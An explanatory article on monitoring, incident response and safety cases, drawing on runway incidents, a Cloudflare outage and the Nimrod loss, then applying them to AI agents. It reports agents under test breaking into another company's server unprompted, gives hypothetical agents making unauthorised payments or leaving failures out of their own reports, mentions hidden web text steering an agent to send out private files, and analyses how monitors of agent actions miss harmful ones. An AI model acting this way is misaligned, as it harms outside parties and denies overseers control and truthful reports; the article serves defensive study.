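# Monitoring and incident response in safety-critical systems, and their use for autonomous software

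## What monitoring and incident response are for

In engineering, monitoring means watching a system while it runs. The monitor can be a person, device or program, and it signals or acts when it detects trouble. Incident response then means stopping the trouble from spreading, restoring normal service and finding out what went wrong. Airlines, nuclear and chemical plants, hospitals, stock exchanges and large computer services all do both, because design and testing never remove every fault before a system goes into use. Engineers developed most of the methods for machines whose behaviour they could largely specify in advance. Companies now also run software that chooses its own actions, and people disagree about how well the older methods work for it.

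### One evening at JFK

On 13 January 2023 controllers at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York cleared a Delta Boeing 737 with 159 people aboard for takeoff. Twenty seconds after the Delta aircraft began to roll, an American Airlines Boeing 777 bound for London crossed the same runway without a clearance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2024), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what happened next. A system called ASDE-X, which tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground, set off an alarm in the control tower. Five seconds later the controller cancelled the takeoff. The Delta aircraft slowed from 121 mph as the 777 crossed in front of it.

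Safety engineers work through a cycle of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and learning, and the evening at JFK involved all five stages. Preparation had taken decades. The NTSB recommended an alarm of this kind in 1991, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, installed one at JFK in 2009.

Detection was less certain than the quick ending suggests. The 777's captain had taken a wrong taxiway while distracted, the other two pilots were busy with tasks inside the cockpit, and the ground controller was looking down. Warning lights at the runway came on too late to stop the 777, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in AeroInside's *American B772 at New York on Jan 13th 2023, runway incursion*. The NTSB concluded that the alarm and the controller's prompt reaction likely prevented an accident.

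The response was a single radio call, and recovery took little work because no aircraft collided. Learning was harder because the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, so later audio had overwritten the conversation investigators wanted, and nobody documented the crew's recollections until a month afterwards. The NTSB still drew lessons, including that pilots should get such warnings directly and not only through the tower.

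Computer security teams used to draw the same stages as a circle, with lessons from each incident informing the next round of preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), no longer uses this model. The circle suited a time when incidents were rare and teams resolved them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the guide recommends that teams share lessons as soon as they identify them, and it treats preparation as ongoing work.

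### Hazard, near miss, incident, accident

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards, gives the example of an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground. It limits the term to states that designers can control and would want to prevent. A release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because designers can't control the wind. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because although flight can lead to harm, it is the purpose of an aircraft and designers would not want to prevent it.

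An accident is an event in which harm occurs. An incident is an event in which a system departs from its intended or authorised behaviour, whether or not harm follows. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident or accident but did not.

Small changes to the JFK story move it from one category to another. Suppose the captain misreads the route and the first officer corrects him before the aircraft turns. The aircraft has stayed on its authorised path, so this is a near miss. If he turns and crosses the runway without clearance, that is an incident, even if the runway is empty. If another aircraft is accelerating towards the crossing, the airport is also in a hazardous state. If the controller then reacts a few seconds later than in the original story and the aircraft collide, the incident is also an accident. The 777's crew makes the same mistake in the last three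 versions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes the general point in *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), which says that "often pure luck" determines whether dangerous circumstances turn into a near miss or an accident.

Official definitions of accidents, incidents and near misses differ. Under eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, part of the US federal regulations, an aircraft accident requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, and damage to wingtips does not count as substantial. If two airliners clip wingtips and no one is hurt, the event is therefore legally an incident, even though it caused damage. NTSB's final report, *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff*, classifies the JFK event as an incident. Under the British Health and Safety Executive's definition, it would be a near miss, because that term covers any event that could have caused injury but did not.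 Counts of "near misses" from two industries may therefore include different kinds of events.

### Layers of defence

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, attributed American aviation's safety record to "extra layers of protection". The idea, also known as defence in depth, is to place several safeguards between a hazard and the harm, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Some safeguards remove the hazard, such as a service road that goes round a runway. Others are rules and permissions, such as the clearance a pilot needs before crossing. Monitoring and response matter once these earlier layers have failed, and how useful an alarm is depends on what someone can still do in the time left.

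Adding layers of protection helps much less if a single condition can disable them all. If three layers each fail independently on one occasion in ten, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of occasions, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that on one occasion in a hundred, some condition disables all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of total failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times as high. A fourth layer with the same weakness only lowers it to about 0.010.

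On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport struck a fire truck. Both pilots died and six people were seriously injured. The collision is a real example of layers failing, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the times needed to follow the layers one by one.

The controller had cleared the jet to land at 23:35:07. At 23:37:04, when the jet was about 4,400 feet from the crossing, he cleared the truck and the vehicles behind it to cross the same runway. ASDE-X, the system that had worked at JFK, gave no alarm. Seven emergency vehicles had been waiting close together, and none had a transponder, the radio device that identifies a vehicle to the system. Their radar echoes merged and separated, the display showed two targets instead of seven, and the software could not form a track reliable enough to predict a conflict. The previous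 May, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Red lights at the runway entrance came on and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, when they went out as designed. The truck had clearance and kept moving. The controller called for it to stop nine seconds before the crash, according to Funk (2026), *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*. One of the truck's two crew members heard the call but didn't know whom it was for. By the time he heard the truck's call sign and understood, the truck had entered the runway.

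These layers were not independent. An emergency elsewhere on the airport had brought out the convoy, whose tight spacing prevented the radar from tracking it. The same emergency occupied the ground controller, so his colleague was transmitting on two radio frequencies. Traffic was also heavy. Funk cites data showing more than double the scheduled arrivals and departures after 10 p.m. The NTSB found two controllers on duty, as scheduled for that shift, but a government source later told CBS News that two others had left early (*LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*, 2026). It is also uncertain whether an alarm would have come soon enough, and Homendy said that investigators needed to do more work to tell.

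People often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through when the holes line up. Leveson and Thomas object that this reduces every accident to a chain of failures, when many arise from unsafe interactions between parts. They treat safety as a control problem, which means deciding which states the system must never enter and then asking how the people and machines controlling it could let it enter them. LaGuardia partly supports their view, since the entrance lights operated as designed, to the second, and technicians had done the weekly maintenance on ASDE-X the day before. The two models are compatible, because Leveson and Thomas count the chain of failures as a special case of their own, and it is still useful to ask what other defences stood in the way.

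### Safety, security and a case that is both

Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns harm that comes about without an adversary, while security concerns harm caused by one. The difference matters for the arithmetic above, which multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails at random. An adversary looks for a way through, as a burglar tries doors until one opens, so the result is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed.

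An internal fault and an attack can look alike while an incident is under way. On 18 November 2025 the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, began returning errors. Cloudflare (2025) traced the cause to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a configuration file. The traffic software had a fixed limit on the file's contents and crashed when it loaded the larger version. An automated test caught the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, but engineers at first suspected an attack. The database rebuilt the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page, which did not run on Cloudflare's equipment, coincidentally went down too. Engineers would respond to an attack by blocking hostile traffic, but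 to fix this fault they had to restore an earlier version of the file. They did that about three hours after the errors began, and full recovery took over two and a half hours more.

The learning stage continued into the following year. A second outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). By the time the repair programme ended in 2026, Cloudflare had made most configuration changes roll out gradually and reverse automatically if errors appeared, and over 200 staff had practised working without their usual tools.

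Some engineers would drop the distinction between inadvertent and intentional losses. The *UMich Aero Lecture* slides on the control approach define an accident as any undesired and unplanned loss, whether its cause is inadvertent or intentional, so the definition also covers security. This works well enough for deciding what to protect, since a runway collision is equally bad whoever causes it, but how to respond still depends on whether someone will react to the defences.

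AI agents also strain the distinction between safety and security. An AI agent is software built on a generative AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a difficult task, and it finds a flaw in another company's server and breaks in, though nobody told it to. Something like this happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company that was broken into has a security problem, with an intruder to expel and passwords to change, while the developer has a safety problem, because its own product departed from its intended behaviour and no person meant any harm. Faults are usually treated more leniently than intruders because faults do not search for weaknesses, but that reason does not apply to an agent that does.

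### The US definitions of October 2026

In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave such events a name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which also sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI since September 2026, so the term implies nothing about how capable a system is.

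The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures are those, explicit or implicit, that define the intended task or keep humans able to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

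NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which Nelson and colleagues take from a 2014 law, covers anything that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, and any violation of security or acceptable-use policies. The wording does not require an attacker, although every example in their guide has one. NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that an SI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be one kind of incident or both.

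| Event | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a stolen password to copy customer files | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page directs an agent to send out private files, and it does | No, because an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes payments that its operator never authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
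| A firewall stops an agent's unprompted attempt to reach an outside server | Probably a near-miss | Depends on the security policy |

In the hidden-text case, the agent does the same damage as it would unprompted, but the agencies want to reserve the label for problems that originate in the agent. They also separate near-misses from incidents, whereas the older definition counts an imminent threat as an incident.

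The definition is still imprecise. It sets no threshold for "significant", and when a limit was only implicit, people can disagree about whether the agent crossed it. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The formal definition is broader, since an event can qualify without affecting any outside party. It also depends on limits set by the operator, who may not be the user.

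### How far anyone can list the actions in advance

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The simplest kind is fixed automation, such as a runway entrance light, which can only turn on or off. One step in Leveson and Thomas's method is to ask how each command a controller can give could be unsafe: missing when needed, present when unwanted, badly timed, or stopped too soon. For a runway light, this step would take an afternoon, and the resulting list would include the late lights at JFK.

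A flight-control computer has more commands, but engineers can still list them before the first flight. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down in cruise for four or five seconds until the autopilot corrected it. Preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation agency BEA, suggests this happened while control was passing between two such computers. The event was unexpected, but pitching the nose down was on the list of commands the computers could give.

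Trading programs also have a short list of commands: buy, sell or cancel, at some price and quantity. A broker can check each order against a limit before sending it. The effects are harder to list, because other traders' programs react within fractions of a second and orders that are harmless individually can together cause harm. A driverless car can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, but whether a command is safe depends on the situation. Hard braking is correct behind a stopped lorry but dangerous on a clear motorway with traffic close behind, so a monitor has to assess the scene as well as the command.

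An AI agent has too many possible actions for anyone to list and review. An agent at a command line acts by writing text, and the text can be a program. The 95 printable ASCII characters can form 95<sup>100</sup> strings of exactly 100 characters, or about 6 × 10<sup>197</sup>. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to review, and one task may take hundreds of commands that each look harmless. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" vulnerabilities, including ones the developers have not found.

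Operators can shorten the list by withholding tools or restricting the agent to a fixed set of network addresses, so that a simple program can check part of its behaviour. These limits make the agent less useful, because people employ agents largely for jobs whose steps nobody has worked out beforehand. For whatever access remains, a monitor has to judge whether an unfamiliar command serves the task that the operator set.

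## Safety cases, and why evidence from before release is not enough

In much of British industry, the decision that a system is fit to run rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the case should show that its authors have identified the risks, put controls in place and arranged to keep checking those controls. The continued checking matters because testing before release can't establish the very low failure rates that the most dangerous systems need.

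### A small safety case

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless cart to carry linen along its ground-floor corridors at night. The main claim is that the cart is safe enough to share those corridors with staff. Nobody can test that directly, so the engineers divide it into smaller claims:

- The cart never travels faster than one metre per second.
- It detects a person ahead from at least two metres away, and misses no more than one person in 1,000.
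- It then stops within half a metre.

Each of these claims needs evidence. The evidence for speed is a limiter built into the motor. The evidence for detection is a trial in which staff walked in front of the cart 3,000 times and it detected them every time. Engineers tested the braking by taking measurements on the hospital's own floor. The argument connects this evidence to the main claim by reasoning that a cart that detects someone at two metres and needs half a metre to stop will not reach them.

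The case looks complete until people look for flaws in it. A cleaner points out that the floors are wet at night, so the engineers repeat the brake test on a wet floor and measure a stopping distance of 0.9 metres, which is still short enough. A nurse points out that people step out of doorways right in front of the cart. The case does not cover this, so the engineers fit a padded bumper and add a claim that a bump at this speed does not injure a healthy adult. Then somebody asks about frail patients who wander at night. The hospital can lock the corridor doors or knowingly accept the risk, but either way the case should record the doubt.

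Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of such an argument to be deductive, meaning that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. The nurse's doorway showed that the cart's argument fell short of this. In a later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they call a recorded doubt a "defeater" and separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. The cart's trial measured no misses in 3,000 staged encounters, but the useful claim is about real ones. To get from one to the other, the engineers need some statistics and have to assume that staff who walk in front of a cart on purpose behave like staff who are distracted.

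### Approval and what follows it

Industries differ in who argues that a system is safe and in what happens after approval. In civil aviation, the regulator writes detailed rules and the manufacturer shows that a design meets them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings rather than in the code. The safety process after certification is called continued airworthiness. Airlines maintain their aircraft and report defects, and the regulator can order changes or ground an aircraft type.

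The Boeing 737 MAX was handled badly both in certification and after its first crash. Certification had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor, which could cause a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Within days of a crash in October 2018, the FAA acted on evidence from operation and ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for that failure, but the order assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and complete the procedure in time. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the type.

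Nuclear operators need a licence, and regulators inspect each plant throughout its life. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at the plants and tracks performance indicators. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, and a plant with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation gets extra attention from the regulator. Meltdowns are far too rare to be a useful measure, but a reactor that keeps shutting down unexpectedly is using its safety systems more often than it should.

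British safety case regimes require the operator to work out what could go wrong and persuade the regulator that the controls are good enough. The offshore oil industry came under such a regime after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain also uses safety cases for nuclear plants and military aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) covers a system's operation, maintenance, later changes and removal from service. Because a safety case is an argument, it can be made for a new kind of machine for which nobody has written rules yet, but it also depends on the skill and honesty of people who want the system approved.

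### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it survives a very short interval of length Δ is 1 − λΔ. Multiplying these chances over all the intervals in t hours gives e<sup>−λt</sup>, the chance of no failure in that time.

Testers don't know λ, but they want to claim that it is below some limit. For 95% confidence, they run the test long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Setting e<sup>−λt</sup> = 0.05, with λ at the limit, gives t = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ. The same rule works for counts, which is why the cart needed 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a claim of one miss in 1,000.

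| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running non-stop | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that even a system that just meets this strict target has about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

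Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait for a single failure, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before it failed, and even with 10,000 units the average wait would be 114 years. One failure would still be too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

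Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record allows anyone to predict. Take an observer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, high rates have become hard to believe, and the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the survival chance e<sup>−λt</sup> over that curve gives

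t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

as the chance of surviving a further t hours. When t equals t<sub>0</sub> this is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and about one chance in eleven of another 10,000. An observer with good reasons to expect a reliable system can predict more, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and little from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds of surviving a million hours and can afford to test for 1,000. They essentially have to believe in the million hours before they begin.

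The same rule applies to miles as to hours. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied it to driverless cars, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a rate that low to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to set an upper limit on their rates.

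These figures are minimums because they assume that test conditions match real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout.

### What else can support the claim

Finding and fixing faults improves software quickly at first, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain cause failures only rarely, so they take much longer to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failure from 98% per input to under 0.1%. They extended the trend and found that the program would meet the airliner target after about 23 bugs had been removed, but that the last one alone would take over 300,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

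Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An input that one programmer handles incorrectly is probably hard, so other programmers are likely to get it wrong too.

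Simulation has made long tests easier to run. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that faster computers had shifted some of the limits on testing. This raises doubts about whether the test equipment can be trusted, particularly the program that marks each answer right or wrong.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that the case for its safety doesn't rely on statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear power station that people fear might explode like a bomb. An argument that the core holds too little fissile material for such an explosion is much stronger than a calculation that the material is unlikely to come together in the wrong way. Mathematical proofs about software work similarly, although they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which can be wrong.

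The industry standard for aircraft software prescribes careful development but sets no failure probability, because the people who wrote it found no method that could justify one. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying by a method that couldn't demonstrate it. Other engineers used the same arithmetic to defend the practice, since regulators can't reasonably ask for a demonstration that is impossible. The results favour the practice to some extent. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Accidents involving software came from wrong or missing requirements, as with MCAS. But airlines built up this record in service, so nobody could have shown it to a regulator before release, and it doesn't transfer to software developed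 in a different way.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop argues that a fleet can be safer than its test record shows if something outside the software can stop a failure from becoming an accident, and if engineers correct each fault once it appears. On this view, safety depends partly on what people do after release, so they need to find out quickly when something is wrong.

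### Turning assumptions into measurements

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, builds this into the safety case through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement in operation, with a limit attached, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the hospital cart, the list might begin like this:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Limit |
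|---|---|---|
| The cart misses at most one person in 1,000 | People detected late or not at all | Three in a month |
| It stops within 0.9 metres on a wet floor | Distance logged at every stop | Any stop over 0.9 metres |
| Patients stay out of these corridors at night | Patients seen there | Any |
| The engineers thought of every hazard | Events of a kind that the case does not mention | Any |

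The limit of three allows for bad luck. If the cart meets 20 people a night, it has about 600 encounters a month. A cart that only just satisfies the claim would miss 0.6 people a month on average and would reach three by chance in about one month out of forty.

When a measurement passes its limit, the hospital should treat the claim as false until someone shows otherwise, even if nobody has been hurt. It first has to decide whether the cart can keep running in the meantime, perhaps more slowly or on fewer corridors. The engineers then find out whether the cart, the assumption or the measurement is at fault. If patients do use the corridors at night, repairing the cart won't help, and the argument has to change. The hospital should not raise the limit just because nothing bad has happened yet.

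Indicators partly overcome the difficulty of measuring rare failures by tracking events that are common enough to count, such as late detections instead of injuries. They help only if the common event does lead to the rare one and somebody has written that assumption down. At LaGuardia, the alarm depended on the radar being able to follow every vehicle. Regularly comparing the vehicles on the airfield with those on the controllers' display might have shown that the radar couldn't do this.

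### How much evidence survives an update

Suppose the cart's maker issues an improved detection program. The brake measurements still apply, provided the new program can't affect the brakes, but the 3,000 clean encounters are evidence only about the old program. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The only way they see to restore confidence is to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

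How long the retest must be depends on what kind of mistake the engineers fear. Say they are 90% sure that the new program is at least as good as the old one, and it gets through 300 fresh trials without a miss. A program bad enough to miss one person in 100 would pass that test only about 5% of the time, so the clean result cuts their doubt from 10% to about 0.5%. A program that misses one in 500, twice the claimed limit, would pass more than half the time, so the doubt falls only to about 6%. A short retest can therefore rule out a gross mistake, but for subtle ones the old evidence is only as strong as the engineers' reasons for thinking that nothing important changed.

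Frequent updates make this worse. At 20 encounters a night, the cart needs 150 nights to collect 3,000. A maker that releases new software every three months would replace each version before it had met enough encounters in service to support the claim. Engineers can partly make up for this by replaying recorded encounters through the new program, or by running it alongside the old one without letting it control the cart. They can also keep the detection software separate from the rest, so that each change puts less of the evidence in doubt. That is harder with a machine-learning model, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

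People sometimes update a system without realising it. Cloudflare's software crashed after a change to database permissions, even though the software itself was the same as the day before.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

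In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the RAF had left the Nimrod's safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few of them knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case didn't address the lack of any fire suppression in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

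Extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests that 30 years without such a fire gives, on its own, only about even odds of 30 more, and only if the aircraft and its work stay the same. But the Nimrod was ageing, its maintenance problems were growing and the RAF was flying it harder. People had also become used to fuel leaks, which had occurred since the 1970s, though each was a warning that fuel could reach places where it shouldn't be.

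Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases several years earlier. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended that they be short and written in-house, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

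People can still collect only favourable evidence under a new name. Bloomfield and Rushby would require whoever writes the case to include their doubts as defeaters, and to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. They also suggest counter-cases, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, "fuel may leak onto the hot pipe" would have been a one-line defeater with no good answer. Somebody still has to think of the defeater and have the standing to insist on a reply, so Haddon-Cave's point about involving maintainers applies here too.

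The numbers in a safety case should also account for doubt about its claims. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that hardly any safety claim is certain. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. If the expert is wrong, the system might in the worst case fail every time. The overall chance of failure could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about one in twenty. The expert needs better grounds for the claim to bring this figure down, because claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely change it. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) remarks that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough are very often wrong, though he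 doesn't attribute this to bad intent.

No one knows whether safety cases with defeaters prevent more accidents than those without them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues (2020) were still setting out what kinds of study could show that safety cases work at all.

### Bloomfield and Rushby on AI

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards and set safety requirements. They then check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product matches that specification, and assemble the safety case.

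Nobody can explain in detail how a trained AI model will behave in a particular situation, which undermines both the specification and the verification in this process. The early steps are even harder for a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters or to help run a chemical plant, and those two jobs have very different hazards. Developers can only test the model from the outside, for example by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests deliver "very low confidence". When the tests find a problem, developers usually adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

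They also think that developers' safety plans cover too few risks. The plans they examined in 2024 focused on catastrophes caused by malicious users and included little about ordinary errors, although a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it every day.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main recommendation is to stop relying on the model. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) describes the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must thoroughly understand the critical parts of a system. If they can't understand the AI, the critical part has to be something else, which could be a simple, separately built guard that checks the AI's actions, with further layers behind it and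 a plan for recovery.

This advice is sound where checking an action is easier than choosing it. A guard can compare a reactor's temperature with a limit without any information about the program that controls the reactor. But a guard that could judge every command an AI agent issues at a command line might have to be about as capable as the agent, and about as hard to understand.

Volume gives AI developers one advantage over aircraft makers. A service that handles ten million tasks a day completes three billion in 300 days, enough by the rule above to support a claim of one failure in a billion tasks. But this works only if the developer leaves the model unchanged for those 300 days, nobody deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail, and someone notices every failure, including any that the agent leaves out of its own reports.

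## Detecting trouble: thresholds, false alarms and overloaded operators

A monitor can only raise an alarm about something it measures. The simplest monitors compare a physical quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tank, with a limit. Others look for departures from normal behaviour, such as a 3 a.m. login by a clerk who has never worked at night. Monitors can also check for broken rules or traces of known attacks, or measure outcomes, such as the share of customers whose requests fail.

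The problems a monitor misses depend partly on what it measures. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compares two of these approaches for computer break-ins. A program that looks for unusual behaviour can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but a patient intruder may gradually train it to classify the intrusion as normal. A program that looks for traces of known attacks has trouble with new ones, and in one large test the detection rates of such programs fell sharply on attacks they had not met before. A monitor that measures outcomes can detect trouble without anyone having predicted the cause, but only after some customers have had a failure.

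### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each event a score and sound an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Axelsson gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also includes Rudolph the reindeer. Lowering the threshold similarly raises both rates.

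The best threshold depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm. If missing a harmful event is 1,000 times as bad, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 1,000. At JFK, a false alarm would have made Delta reject a takeoff unnecessarily, while a missed one could have killed everyone on two aircraft, so a low threshold made sense. But this calculation counts every false alarm as equally bad, however many came before it. In practice, people stop responding to a monitor that is usually wrong, even when its alarms are true.

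### Why rare events swamp a good detector

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.5 harmful actions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. Write H for a harmful action and A for an alarm. The chance that an action is harmful, given that the alarm sounded, is

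P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / [P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | not H) P(not H)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.95 × 0.00001 / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999), or about 0.0094. The second term in the denominator is about 100 times the first, because harmless actions are so much more common. A perfect detection rate would therefore barely help, raising the answer from 0.94% to 0.99%. Lowering the false alarm rate helps far more:

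| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.00095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor can flag only about one in 105,000 harmless actions. Raising the threshold isn't enough by itself, because the monitor would then miss more harmful actions. If the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to make half the alarms real cuts the detection rate from 95% to about 65%, so the monitor would miss three or four harmful actions a day instead of one every two days.

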